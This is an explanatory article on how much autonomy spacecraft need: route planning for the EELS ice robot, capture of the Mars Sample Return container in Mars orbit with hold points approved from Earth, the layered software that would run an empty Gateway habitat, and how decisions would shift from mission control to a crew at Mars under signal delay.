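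The software also limits the chance of an accident when it plans a route. EELS has to stop and raise its head to map its surroundings. Between scans it feels its way forward, and its position gets less certain with every meter. The best route and the best places to scan therefore depend on each other.

Suppose that the typical position error grows by 5 cm per meter, and that the chance of slipping over an edge must stay below 1 percent at every point. With normally distributed errors, the robot must then keep at least 2.33 times its typical error away from the edge. If it crawls 2 minutes per meter and needs 10 minutes for a scan, two routes around a crevasse compare as follows:

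| | Near the edge | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edge | 30 cm | 60 cm |
| Length of route | 10 m | 12 m |
| Farthest it can crawl between scans | 2.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Scans on the way | 3 | 2 |
| Total time | 50 min | 44 min |

A planner that picked the shortest route first and added the scans afterwards would choose the slower option. EELS plans the route and scans together. Thakker and colleagues report that this works better than planning in two steps, but the result depends on how accurately the robot estimates the growth of the error, and that estimate could be badly wrong on unfamiliar ice. People on Earth would still set the 1 percent limit on how much danger the robot may accept.

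### How close these probes are to flying

Engineers have tested most parts of a cryobot separately, but nobody has yet run a nuclear-heated probe, its communications link and its software together through deep, cold ice. NASA JPL estimates that a flight-ready probe would have a mass of 300 to 500 kg and that a mission would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The heat source alone would use more than 12 years of American plutonium production at the target rate of 1.5 kg a year.

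NASA has paid for this work through small technology programs. SWIM received grants in 2021 and 2022, and the agency was supporting work on better tethers in 2024. The work published since 2025 is still research on prototypes and concepts. *ARCSnake V2* (2025) presents an amphibious snake robot driven by screws, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) includes an ocean explorer among three mission concepts, but neither the robot nor the explorer is funded for flight.

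Ono and colleagues argue that a probe beneath an ice shell would need much more authority to act on its own than a Mars rover. NASA learned to explore Mars over 22 missions, each building on the last, but a trip to Saturn takes about ten years, so the first probe might have to do the work of several. The long trip is a good reason to build a probe that can adapt, but a weaker reason to let it adapt without approval from Earth, because a cryobot that takes three years to reach the ocean can usually wait two days for new software.

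## How can a spacecraft capture a sample container in Mars orbit?

NASA and ESA spent years designing Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring the Perseverance rover's samples to Earth. A small rocket would carry up to 30 sample tubes off Mars in a container about 24 cm long and 22 cm wide, and leave it in orbit. The container would have no engine and no radio. ESA's Earth Return Orbiter would have to find it, fly up to it, catch it and seal it for the trip home. The container would first appear as a dot, as DART's target did, but DART was meant to crash, while the orbiter would have to arrive at a few centimeters per second.

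The program lost its funding in January 2026, but its engineers had already published much of the plan for the capture. The approach distances in the table come from *Guidance, Navigation & Control on-board architecture for Mars Sample Return Rendezvous*, by Falcoz, Blanc-Paques and colleagues. The search times come from *Target Detection and Orbit Determination for Mars Sample Return*, by Olikara, Martin-Mur and colleagues (2024).

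| Phase | Distance to the container | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rocket's upper stage, then the container | up to 1,500 km | 3–8 days, then 15 days | Earth |
| Match the container's orbit | down to 30 km | a few weeks | Earth |
| Check the camera | about 30 km | about a day | Earth |
| Approach in stages | 30 km to 60 m | depends on the approvals | Earth approves each stage, the orbiter flies it |
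| Final approach | 60 m to 1.2 m | 20–49 min | Earth approves the start, the orbiter does the rest |
| Drift | last 1.2 m | 24–60 s | nobody, because it is too late to stop |
| Capture | inside the orbiter | seconds | the orbiter |
| Inspect and seal | inside the orbiter | no urgent deadline | Earth checks a picture first |

The published designs differ in some distances. In *MSR-ERO Rendezvous Navigation Sensors and Image Processing* (Kanani, Marchand and colleagues, 2023), the approach starts at roughly 50 km and the final leg at 100 meters.

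### The search

The rocket's upper stage would fly unguided, so nobody could predict its orbit closely. In the harder cases that Olikara and colleagues simulated, its average height could be about 90 km more or less than planned. A spacecraft in a higher orbit takes longer to go around, so the error builds up:

distance gained or lost per orbit = 3π × difference in average height

An error of 90 km grows by about 850 km with each two-hour orbit. After little more than a day, the upper stage and the container could be anywhere along their path around Mars.

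The orbiter would look for the upper stage first, because the stage is bigger than the container and carries a radio beacon. Every ten minutes, the orbiter would take 20 pictures in quick succession and send them to Earth. People could flip through them and look for a moving dot, which is how Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930. Software could also guess the dot's motion, shift the pictures to cancel it and add them together. If the guess is right, the dot stands out about 4.5 (√20) times more clearly than in a single picture.

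With the pictures and the beacon, engineers would know the upper stage's orbit well enough within five and a half days in 99 percent of the simulated cases. Without the beacon, this would take a little over eight days. The orbiter would then move to a better position to search for the container. A single sighting would reduce the uncertainty in the container's average height from several kilometers to about 10 meters.

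People can do all this from Earth because there is no rush to collect the container. The rocket is supposed to leave it high enough to stay in orbit for at least ten years, according to Martin-Mur, Sánchez Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *The NASA/ESA Mars Sample Return Campaign*. The orbiter can take a few weeks to let its orbit and the container's drift into the same plane.

### Measuring distance with a camera

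The orbiter's camera covers 4.5 degrees with 1,020 pixels, so at 30 km each pixel spans 2.3 meters. The container fills about a tenth of a pixel and appears as a dot of light. Software finds the dot's center, which gives the container's direction but not its distance.

The container appears as a dot in the orbiter's pictures. The dot's brightness is a poor guide to distance, because the container may tumble up to 30 times a minute and reflect more or less light as it turns. The dot's motion doesn't reveal the distance either, because a container twice as far away and moving twice as fast relative to the orbiter would follow the same path across the pictures.

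The orbiter therefore fires its thrusters by a known amount and measures how far the dot shifts from where it would otherwise have been. In simplified form,

distance = sideways shift of the orbiter / change in direction in radians

If the burn carries the orbiter 300 meters off its old path and the dot shifts by 0.01 radians, or 130 pixels, the container is 30 km away. A one-pixel error in measuring the shift would change that estimate by about 230 meters, so the software combines many measurements in a navigation filter, as Dragonfly's software does.

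At 30 km, about 140 stars bright enough to cause confusion may cross the camera's view. Engineers on Earth would predict which stars will appear and send the list to the orbiter, which would ignore those parts of the picture. People must check the camera's measurements against the original pictures and approve them before the software may use them to steer.

The camera needs sunlight on the container, so it can measure the direction to the container for at most 39 percent of each orbit. The rest of the time, the software predicts the container's position with a model of Mars's uneven gravity.

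At about 400 meters, the orbiter switches to a lidar, which measures distance directly and works in the dark. The lidar detects only the near side of the container, so the software adds about 7 cm to find the middle.

### Where the orbiter has to stop

The orbiter is to stop at about 30 km, 5 km, 1 km, 400 meters and 60 meters from the container. At each of these hold points, people check its data, update its settings and decide whether it may go on, and it stays there unless approval arrives.

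At the more distant hold points, the orbiter flies slightly higher or lower than the container, so that the two slowly drift apart. By the formula above, a height difference of 20 meters adds about 190 meters of distance per orbit. If the orbiter lost its engines or its computer, it would keep drifting away from the container instead of hitting it.

The orbiter can sometimes proceed without waiting for further approval from Earth. After people approve its departure from 1 km, it makes a first pass around the container while they check the lidar's first measurements. Unless they object, it continues to the next hold point and stops there by itself on the second pass.

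Between hold points, the software calculates and carries out the burns. Slow communication with Earth matters most when the orbiter is close to the container. If people took eight hours to plan each burn, a 20-meter error in the orbiter's average height would put it 750 meters out of position after four orbits. A mission could plan around such an error at a distance of 5 km, but at 400 meters the error could cause a collision.

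The orbiter has an avoidance burn ready for the parts of the approach where it could hit the container if it drifted. A second computer, with its own sensors and thrusters, can carry out the burn if the main computer fails. The orbiter can also abort the approach if it leaves the permitted corridor, and ESA says it could try again later.

### The last 60 meters

The orbiter covers the last 60 meters at 2 to 5 cm per second. If a signal takes 10 minutes each way, the orbiter travels

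5 cm/s × 1,200 s = 60 m

between sending a measurement and receiving a correction. At that speed, an instant answer to the first picture of the final approach would arrive as the orbiter reached the container. With Mars at its farthest, the orbiter would travel 134 meters in the same time, and with Mars at its closest almost 19.

The orbiter has to meet the container within 10 cm of the center line. An uncorrected sideways drift of 1 mm per second would put it 1.2 meters off after 20 minutes, twelve times the permitted error. The lidar measures the container's position twice a second during this leg, and the software corrects the orbiter's path with short thruster firings.

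Kanani and colleagues write that people could still order a retreat during the close approach. Whether the order could arrive in time depends on the orbiter's speed. At 2 cm per second, the orbiter takes 49 minutes to reach the point where it can no longer brake. With a 20-minute round trip for signals, people could respond to anything that went wrong in the first 29 minutes, less the time they needed to decide. At 5 cm per second, they could watch the approach, but any order to retreat would arrive too late.

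At 1.2 meters from the container, the orbiter's thrusters can no longer prevent contact. The orbiter has already stopped correcting its position, and it now disables its fault protection until the capture is over, much as other spacecraft do while entering orbit around a planet. It drifts the rest of the way, which takes 24 seconds at 5 cm per second. In that time, a sideways speed of 4 mm per second would use up the whole 10 cm margin. At 2 cm per second the drift takes a minute, and a sideways speed of less than 2 mm per second would use up the margin. A slower approach therefore gives Earth more time but requires a lower sideways speed during the final drift.

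### What triggers the capture

A command opens the capture system's lid before the container arrives, according to *Vision System for the Mars Sample Return Capture, Containment and Return System* (2024). A paddle then swings in behind the container to trap it.

The container enters a cone crossed by two layers of light beams, with 14 beams in each. Church, Guzman-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *A High-Reliability Photoelectric Detection System for Mars Sample Return’s Orbiting Sample*, describe the sequence that triggers the paddle:

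1. The container blocks beams in the outer layer.
2. It blocks beams in both layers.
3. The outer layer clears while the inner one is still blocked.

The third step shows that the whole container has passed the outer layer, which lies just inside the paddle's path. The paddle could knock the container back out if it swung earlier, or let it bounce off the far end of the cone and escape if it swung too late. If the container has 20 cm of free space ahead of it and bounces back at its full speed of 5 cm per second, the paddle has eight seconds to close. That is too short to consult Earth, because a signal would take at least six minutes to get there and back.

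The electronics read the beams about 40 times a second. A layer counts as blocked only if every working beam in a group of six neighbors is dark for several readings in a row, so a single faulty sensor cannot release the paddle. Two separate sets of electronics each control half the beams, and either set can detect the container alone. Both run throughout the capture, because switching to a spare would take too long.

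Once the paddle has closed, the remaining steps are less urgent. The paddle pushes the container to the end of the cone, where a camera photographs it for people on Earth. They check which way the container is facing and can have it turned by 180 degrees. The system then sterilizes the outside with ultraviolet light, attaches a lid and loads the container into the capsule that will land on Earth.

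### What two lunar dockings showed

China has twice moved samples from one spacecraft to another in lunar orbit. Chang'e-5's ascent vehicle docked with its orbiter in December 2020, and Chang'e-6's did so in June 2024. In both missions, controllers on Earth guided the early maneuvers and onboard systems flew the final approach. Claws on the orbiter then gripped the ascent vehicle, and a mechanism moved the sample container across.

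These dockings are the closest evidence from actual flights that the whole sequence can work far from Earth, from launching samples off another world to loading them into a return capsule. But a signal takes less than three seconds to travel to the Moon and back. A spacecraft approaching at 5 cm per second moves about 14 cm in that time, so controllers on Earth could still have ordered a retreat during the last few meters.

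The ascent vehicles also made capture easier. They could steer and hold themselves steady, purpose-built equipment could locate them, and they had fittings for the claws to grip. The Mars container had none of these advantages, so the lunar missions did not test searching for a faint dot, measuring distance with a camera or catching a tumbling object.

Kanani and colleagues report that lidars of the same family as the Mars mission's have flown to the International Space Station more than ten times. Lidars from this family also helped two commercial spacecraft dock with satellites in Earth orbit that were not designed for docking, though those satellites were much larger than the sample container.

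The evidence for the whole approach to Mars Sample Return's container comes from simulation. Falcoz and colleagues report that the simulated orbiter met the 10 cm requirement. The engineers still planned to rehearse the last 25 meters in a laboratory with a real lidar.

### Where the missions stand

The United States Congress ended the program's funding after cost estimates reached $11 billion, according to Bug's *Otkazana je NASA-ina misija povrataka uzoraka Marsovog tla na Zemlju*. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, said that Europe could not pay for the mission alone. The Earth Return Orbiter had already passed a detailed design review that allowed manufacturers to start making its parts. However, it cannot collect the samples without the American rocket that would launch them into Mars orbit and the American system that would capture them.

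On November 9, 2026, NASA presented a study called the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture. Anderson (2026), in *Mars Sample Return*, reports that the study team will start work in January 2027 and deliver its final report in the winter of 2027–28. The team is to review earlier lessons and current capabilities, then recommend a way to retrieve the samples. The study does not commit NASA to a mission, to a capture in Mars orbit or to ESA's orbiter.

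China's Tianwen-3 may be the first mission to do this. *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028* reports that two Long March 5 rockets are to launch it around 2028 and that it should bring back about 500 grams of samples around 2031. *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026) reports that the mission had reached the prototype stage by September 2026. The mission consists of a lander, an ascent vehicle, a service module, an orbiter and a return module.

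This list implies that the ascent vehicle will deliver the samples to the orbiter above Mars, but China has not explained how in its recent announcements. Koeppel (2026), in *Meet the next generation of Mars exploration*, calls public details of the mission scarce. If the ascent vehicle can steer and hold itself steady until it meets the orbiter, China could reuse much of what it learned at the Moon. If it releases a passive container, the orbiter will have to find and catch it, like ESA's.

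## Who runs a space habitat when no crew is aboard?

The Lunar Gateway, a small space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, would have been empty for about 11 months of every year and for up to three years at a time. *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, by Badger, Strawser and Claunch, gives these figures and describes the kind of software that would have run the station. NASA paused the Gateway in March 2026, but a ship waiting for its crew in Mars orbit would need the same kind of software.

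### What changes when the astronauts leave

On the International Space Station, astronauts do many repairs by hand. When a computer unit fails, controllers on Earth read its logs and restart it. If that doesn't help, an astronaut replaces it. Astronauts also take samples, track down leaks and notice burning smells or rattling fans.

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) examines a ship that would wait in Mars orbit while its crew worked on the surface. The mission would spend about 500 days at Mars, and the crew would need the ship to get home. The study found that most of the ship's systems would have to keep running while nobody was aboard.

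A cabin needs just as much attention when it is empty. The software would shut off the oxygen supply to reduce the risk of fire and maintain a minimum pressure with nitrogen. It would dry the air so that water didn't condense on the cold walls, then let the cabin cool, which slows the growth of microbes. Fans would keep running, because the sensors can measure the air accurately only if it is well mixed. Before leaving, the crew would use up much of the stored water, and the recycling system would be flushed with a disinfectant. Pumps that might seize up would run from time to time.

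Before the astronauts returned, the software would have to restore the pressure and oxygen, warm the cabin and filter out fumes that had built up. If it couldn't confirm that the air was safe, they would have to enter in protective equipment, possibly full spacesuits.

Safe mode is less useful on a habitat than on a robotic probe, because a leaking pipe keeps leaking after the computer has stopped its other work. The table shows how much less often people could intervene on the Mars ship than they do today, mostly on the space station. The last two columns give the time before a fault does serious harm if no person responds.

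| Task | Time between commands today | Needed on the empty ship | Time to respond today | Needed on the empty ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control cabin pressure | minutes | weeks to months | minutes to hours | hours |
| Manage water | hours | weeks to months | minutes for a leak | hours for a leak |
| Adjust coolant loops | minutes | a month | minutes to hours | hours |
| Distribute power | months | months to years | milliseconds | hours to years |
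| Control orientation | hours to days | months | seconds to minutes | hours |

Software can give people more time to respond. If equipment short-circuits, for example, software can disconnect it at once, leaving people hours or longer to decide what to do next.

### Three layers of control

The Gateway's designers divided control among three layers of software. At the bottom, each subsystem's software, such as that for power or life support, would manage its own equipment. A module manager would coordinate the subsystems in one module. At the top, the Vehicle System Manager would coordinate the whole station and report to people on Earth or on board.

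Each layer would handle the problems it could and pass the rest up. Suppose a circuit trips and an air monitor loses power. The life support software detects that the monitor has stopped but can't determine whether it is broken or has no power. The power software has detected the tripped circuit. Neither may query the other directly, so both report to the module manager, which instructs the life support software to wait while the power software resets the circuit. If the circuit trips again because an experiment is drawing too much current, the module manager can switch the experiment off. If the trouble began with the solar arrays, which are on another module, the Vehicle System Manager takes over.

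People could change how much the software was allowed to do. *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, by Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, describes settings that range from full autonomy to manual control by a crew. In a 2018 study, Badger proposes that the vehicle manager's authority should depend on how soon a fault will do harm and how certain the software is of the right response. Badger leaves open whether software that finds two equally good plans should pick one or ask Earth.

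*Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) explains that the first version of the vehicle manager would mainly have kept the station safe by handling faults. A later version was to run normal operations for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even if something failed.

### Why 21 days, when the Moon is so close?

*An Autonomous Power Controller for the NASA Human Deep Space Gateway* cites time lag and limited bandwidth as reasons why controllers could not run the Gateway as they run the space station. The lag alone is a poor reason, because the Moon is only about 1.3 light-seconds away and Soviet operators drove two Lunokhod rovers there from Earth in the early 1970s with the same delay. Badger, Strawser and Claunch themselves expected communication with the Gateway to be frequent and fast.

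Anderson and Badger give three other reasons: long interruptions in contact, preparation for Mars and lower operating costs.

The interruptions were partly deliberate. In 2018, NASA planned to limit communication with the empty station to 8 hours a week, to practice running it like a distant robotic spacecraft. If those hours were split equally between two evenly spaced contacts, the station would go 80 hours at a time without contact.

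The limit would also have reduced the number of staff needed. Keeping one control desk occupied around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time people. Keeping it occupied for eight hours a week takes a fifth of one person's working time, although engineers would still have to study the data and prepare commands between contacts.

The 21-day requirement fits Mars better than the Moon. The Gateway's planned orbit would have kept Earth in view almost all the time, so only a breakdown or a decision on Earth could have cut contact for three weeks. Badger's Mars ship would have to operate without contact with Earth for two to three weeks at solar conjunction. NASA was apparently using the Gateway to practice for more distant habitats.

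### A coolant leak, step by step

A slow water leak from a cooling loop into the cabin affects several systems at once. In a simulation by Badger and colleagues, the extra moisture made the life support system raise the cabin temperature, so the heaters drew more power. When the station passed into shadow and ran on its batteries, the extra load could expose a weak battery cell.

This example follows the published design but uses invented numbers. A loop holds 60 kg of water, loses 100 grams an hour and stops working when less than 48 kg is left. The time to effect is therefore 120 hours.

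An alarm set to go off when 10 percent of the water is gone would sound after 60 hours. Software that follows the trend might detect the loss after 10 hours, when the loop has lost 1 kg and 110 hours remain.

The cooling software detects only a falling water level, which could mean a leak or a bad sensor. Life support detects rising humidity. From both readings, the module manager infers that the water is probably leaking into the cabin, since neither a bad sensor nor a leak to the outside would make the air damp.

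To find the leak, the cooling software closes the valves on one branch of the loop at a time and checks whether the coolant level stops falling. It has to wait after each change for the system to settle. Once it finds the leaking branch, it keeps those valves shut.

The station can now remove less heat. If its equipment produces 2.6 kW and the remaining cooling can remove only 2 kW, equipment producing 0.6 kW must be switched off. The Vehicle System Manager chooses what to switch off, because the equipment may be in several modules and the batteries must last through the next period of shadow. It would switch off an experiment before a computer that controls the station.

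At the next contact, the station reports what it did. Badger's study calls for the software to record its reasons too, so that controllers can see, for example, that it switched off an experiment to save the cooling system rather than because the experiment had failed. People can then check the diagnosis and decide which parts the next crew should bring.

Engineers on Earth might not have been able to handle the leak in time. If the software noticed it just after a contact, they would not hear about it for 80 hours. If they then needed a day to decide what to do, they would miss the rest of that contact, and their commands would arrive 164 hours after the software noticed the leak, more than two days too late. With continuous contact, they could have dealt with it in a day or two.

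### What the tests have shown

Badger and colleagues also simulated the tripped circuit while an Orion capsule was approaching to dock. A rule required the approach to pause if the habitat's air was unacceptable, and the air monitor had lost power. The vehicle manager paused the approach, had the faulty experiment switched off and resumed the approach once the monitor was working again.

The software reportedly worked as expected in both simulations. This suggests that the layers can work together, but two prepared faults are a poor guide to how often the software would misread an unanticipated one.

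An earlier test used more realistic power equipment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a vehicle manager that ran an empty habitat through a 55-minute eclipse with 13 real and simulated pieces of equipment drawing power. The team later increased the number of pieces to 24, with about 50 operating limits. The test habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft. Its model contained 159 possible faults, compared with 5,000 in a model of the Orion capsule. Badger and colleagues add that the test did not show how the subsystems would affect one another.

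*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* describes a prototype for the Gateway that detected failures in simulated engine burns and replanned. According to Aerospace America, a September 2019 demonstration also tested whether a stand-in for the station could choose which data Earth needed most.

The complete station would have been the hardest part to test. Different countries and companies were building its modules, so for most of the project the vehicle manager's developers had only simplified versions of the other software. Dabney and colleagues warn that the real modules might interact in unexpected ways. In an example from Badger's study, one programmer uses 0 to mean that a lamp is on and another uses 1, so each program works on its own but they fail when connected.

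To catch such mistakes, the developers wrote contracts between the programs. Each contract states what a program may assume about the data it receives and what it guarantees about the data it sends. For example, a contract might require a power reading to be between 0 and 100. The software can check these conditions while it runs, and Badger and colleagues found that the checks quickly exposed errors during development.

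### Replacing the astronauts' hands

Software can close a valve that has a motor, but it can't replace a broken pump. Badger's study describes three ways to manage without an astronaut: install a spare beside each important part, send a robot to make the repair, or accept the risk until the crew returns.

Suppose a habitat has ten identical pumps, each with a 5 percent chance of failing while nobody is aboard. If each had a second pump installed beside it, equally likely to fail, there would be a 97.5 percent chance that all ten jobs would still get done. A robot that replaced failed pumps from a store of two working spares could raise that to 98.8 percent, and the habitat would carry eight fewer pumps. But if the robot itself had a 10 percent chance of being out of order, the chance would drop to 95 percent. A robot saves weight only if it is reliable and can reach and grip the parts.

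Robots could also carry sensors around the habitat, which might avoid the need to install them everywhere. NASA has tried this on the space station with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies through the cabin using fans. In one test, an Astrobee searched for the cause of a simulated rise in carbon dioxide and found a sock blocking an air vent. It then had to call for help to remove the sock.

A more recent Astrobee test, of flying rather than caretaking, shows how a robot can fail safely. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) reports that software trained by trial and error failed in its first attempt to dock. The robot detected that it was too far out of position, switched to its standard controller and stayed where it was. A person ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the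 station lost its signal to Earth during the maneuver. The trained software was less accurate than the standard controller.

Repairs are harder than inspections. Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot, arrived at the space station in 2011 and practiced operating switches and knobs on a test panel. It never took over the station's maintenance, and NASA brought it back to Earth in 2018 after an electrical fault.

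In 2019, NASA funded two research institutes, led by Purdue University and the University of California, Davis, to study how habitats could cope with damage. Purdue's team has built computer models and laboratory equipment to study how events such as a meteorite strike would affect a habitat's pressure, temperature and power. These tools can help designers compare repair strategies, but they can't show how well a habitat would survive years without a crew.

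### From lunar orbit to the surface

On March 24, 2026, NASA announced it was pausing the Gateway indefinitely to focus on a base on the Moon's surface, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Daily Sabah's *NASA pivots to Moon base with $20B plan, puts Gateway on hold* (2026) reported that NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency would reuse suitable equipment.

Work then stopped on HALO, the module where the Gateway's first crews would have lived. РБК-Україна's *Місячна база під загрозою* gives two likely reasons: the module would weigh 8 to 9 metric tons, which is a lot to land on the Moon, and its metal had corroded. Berger's *NASA halts Northrop Grumman's work on Lunar Gateway's HALO module* reports that the station's power and propulsion module is to become part of a test of nuclear-electric propulsion.

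Some of HALO's technology may still reach the Moon. According to Darth Sahara's *Gateway не построят как планировали* (2026), the module's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, plans three demonstration missions with its power, communication and control systems, and Canada is adapting the station's robotic arm for work on the lunar surface. The missions should also allow earlier tests of autonomy, according to 24tv.ua's *Друге життя Gateway*. But Space Daily's *The Moon's south pole can spend days in darkness* (2026) reported on August 14 that NASA had not yet decided how to reuse HALO. It is also unclear whether these plans will include the Vehicle System Manager.

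A lunar base could need similar software. NASA wants to send a crew every six months after the first landings, so unless each crew stays until the next one arrives, the base will be empty between visits. Because the Moon is close, controllers on Earth could look after the base during those months if NASA paid for the staff and antenna time.

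## Which decisions would pass from mission control to a crew at Mars?

A Mars crew of about four to six astronauts could make repairs that software on an empty ship cannot, but it would also have to take over much of mission control's work. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 80 specialists on the ground share this work for the International Space Station at any moment. These specialists monitor the station's data, detect failures, plan the response and follow the astronauts' progress through procedures.

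### Who runs the space station today

Ground controllers command nearly all of the station's systems. Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*, count 22 specialties in mission control and about 660 years of combined experience at its consoles, or nearly eight years per person.

Planners on the ground also write the schedule. *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*, by Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues, describes how planners time each astronaut's activities to within five minutes. In the last six days before a plan takes effect, any change needs approval from every control center involved, and nobody changes the plan on the day. Astronauts can pick extra jobs from a list of low-priority tasks, but as of 2024 they could not rearrange their own schedules (Marquez, 2024).

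Mission control also leads when something fails. When one of the station's two external cooling loops shut down in 2013, controllers dealt with the alarms and told the astronauts to carry on with their planned work.

### Who would decide what

Parisi and colleagues outline how this arrangement stops working as the delay grows. With a round-trip delay of about 3 seconds, astronauts have to do the piloting, as they did when they landed on the Moon. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers can no longer reliably correct a task while the crew performs it. Somewhere between one and five minutes, the crew has to make urgent decisions alone, and at about ten minutes it has to manage the whole ship. The thresholds above 3 seconds are estimates, because no crew has travelled much farther than the Moon.

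A radio signal takes 6 to 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nearly all urgent decisions would pass to the crew. Earth could keep the decisions that can wait. The table sorts decisions by comparing how long it would take to get an answer from Earth with how soon the problem would take effect. All times are approximate.

| Decision | Time to effect | Who would decide | What Earth could contribute |
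|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a fire, an air leak or toxic fumes | seconds to minutes | crew and automatic systems | training and procedures beforehand |
| Stabilize the ship after an urgent fault | minutes to hours | crew | diagnosis and a repair plan once the ship is stable |
| Change the day's schedule | minutes to a day | crew, within limits from Earth | priorities and a draft plan |
| Choose samples on a surface walk | minutes to hours | crew, unless the choice can wait | a list of targets, and some answers during the walk |
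| Treat an injury or illness | minutes to weeks | crew at first | specialists' advice on slower conditions |
| Change the mission's goals | weeks to years | Earth, after consulting the crew | the decision itself |

On a surface walk, the order of the work determines how much scientists on Earth can decide. Suppose two astronauts photograph three outcrops at the start of a six-hour walk. If a signal takes 20 minutes each way and the scientists need half an hour to choose where to drill, their answer arrives after 70 minutes. The astronauts can do other work until then. But if a rock breaks open just before they have to leave, they must decide themselves whether to take a piece.

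Medical care would also be split between Earth and the crew. The Planetary Society's *Are we ready to send humans to Mars?* describes an illness on the space station that the crew managed with advice from medical experts and supplies sent quickly from Earth. At Mars, the experts could still advise, but supplies would not arrive in time. Surgeons on Earth could not operate by remote control either. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, by Rader, Reagan and colleagues, reports that remote surgery failed in NASA's undersea rehearsals when the delay was more than about a second.

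People on Earth can still set the mission's goals, because goals rarely need to change within a day. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) already sets out scientific objectives for human missions and puts the crew's health and safety ahead of research. A crew could therefore cancel a dangerous walk on its own authority, even if the walk served the top scientific objective.

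### A failed pump, minute by minute

In this invented example, a pump that cools the ship's air-purifying equipment stops. The equipment will overheat in 45 minutes, and signals between the ship and Earth take 20 minutes each way.

| Minute | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pump stops and an alarm sounds. | Controllers see normal readings from 20 minutes ago. |
| 3 | Two astronauts begin the restart procedure. The others switch off equipment they can spare. | |
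| 12 | The restart fails. | |
| 20 | The crew starts the spare pump. | The first alarm arrives. |
| 32 | | Controllers learn that the restart failed. |
| 35 | | They advise the crew to start the spare pump. |
| 38 | The spare pump leaks, so the crew stops it and switches off the air-purifying equipment. | |
| 40 | | Controllers learn that the crew has started the spare pump. |
| 55 | The advice to start the spare pump arrives. | |
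| 58 | | Controllers learn about the leak. |

The crew receives the advice 55 minutes after the alarm, the same figure that Vera and colleagues reach by allowing controllers 15 minutes to work on the problem. Controllers kept receiving data while they worked, but the newest data they had when they sent their message was from minute 15. That data is 40 minutes old when the crew reads the advice, and it would be just as old if controllers had worked faster. The advice was reasonable when controllers sent it, but following it at minute 55 would restart the leak. If controllers need another 15 minutes after learning about the leak, their corrected advice arrives at minute 93.

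Once the crew has switched the equipment off, the situation is less urgent. Four people breathe out about 4 kg of carbon dioxide a day, which raises the concentration in a 150-cubic-meter cabin by about 0.06 percentage points an hour. At that rate, it takes more than eight hours to rise by half a percentage point. This is enough time for several exchanges with Earth, so controllers can help find the cause and plan the repair.

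### Replays of real failures

A Mars crew should expect several urgent faults. Vera and colleagues report 362 faults during the Apollo program, 35 of them significant, or about three per mission. *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) reports 67 high-priority faults on the space station from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 33 needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. The rate was about 3 to 4 a year in the station's first six years.

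At the station's rate of 1.7 urgent faults a year, a mission of two and a half years would have about four. If faults occurred at random, the crew would have a 1.4 percent chance of facing none. On a 400-day trip, the crew would face about two and have a 16 percent chance of facing none. The rate may be too high for a Mars ship, because the station is a large vehicle with many parts that can fail, or too low, because the ship would be new. Valinia and colleagues conclude that a faster trip would reduce the number of faults, but the crew would still need to be able to handle them without Earth.

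Parisi and colleagues went through records of real missions and asked what a delay would have changed, to find out which tasks would move on board. Even the round-trip delay expected on future Moon missions, 5 to 14 seconds including the time added by the communications network, could matter. On Apollo 16, controllers spotted loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they caught on something. They also stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a longer delay, either warning might have come too late.

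After an explosion in Apollo 13's main spacecraft, controllers believed that its last working fuel cell would run for only 18 more minutes. The crew first had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, which normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out, while the three astronauts asked questions and repeated the steps back. If radio signals had taken 14 seconds to make the round trip, 20 such exchanges would have meant almost five minutes of waiting. With the longest delay at Mars, the fuel cell would have run out before the crew got its first answer.

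A Mars crew might face a failure like the one in 2013, when a cooling loop on the space station shut down because it was too cold. Equipment could overheat if the loop stayed off, but running it too cold could freeze water in a heat exchanger and let toxic ammonia into the cabin. More than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour. Controllers restarted the pump and set a valve to stop the cooling, but the loop stayed too cold. The valve was about 30 degrees out of position, and no sensor measured its position directly. Ground teams worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts finally replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

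In the Mars version, a crew of four would immediately have to sort through the alarms and restart the pump. One astronaut would carry out the procedure and a second would check each step. The other two would decide which equipment to switch off or cool another way. When the loop stayed cold, the crew would have to test the valve by hand, because controllers would not risk sending commands without knowing the ship's current state. The astronauts would also keep Earth informed throughout. Parisi and colleagues call this an overwhelming amount of work for a small crew. No crew acted out the replay, so it shows which tasks would move on board but not how well astronauts would perform them.

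### What the crew would need

During the cooling failure, engineers consulted the pump's history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. A Mars ship would have to carry such records and software to help the crew find the right page while alarms are sounding. The ship would also need more sensors. A sensor measuring the valve's position directly could have shown at once that the valve had not moved as far as commanded.

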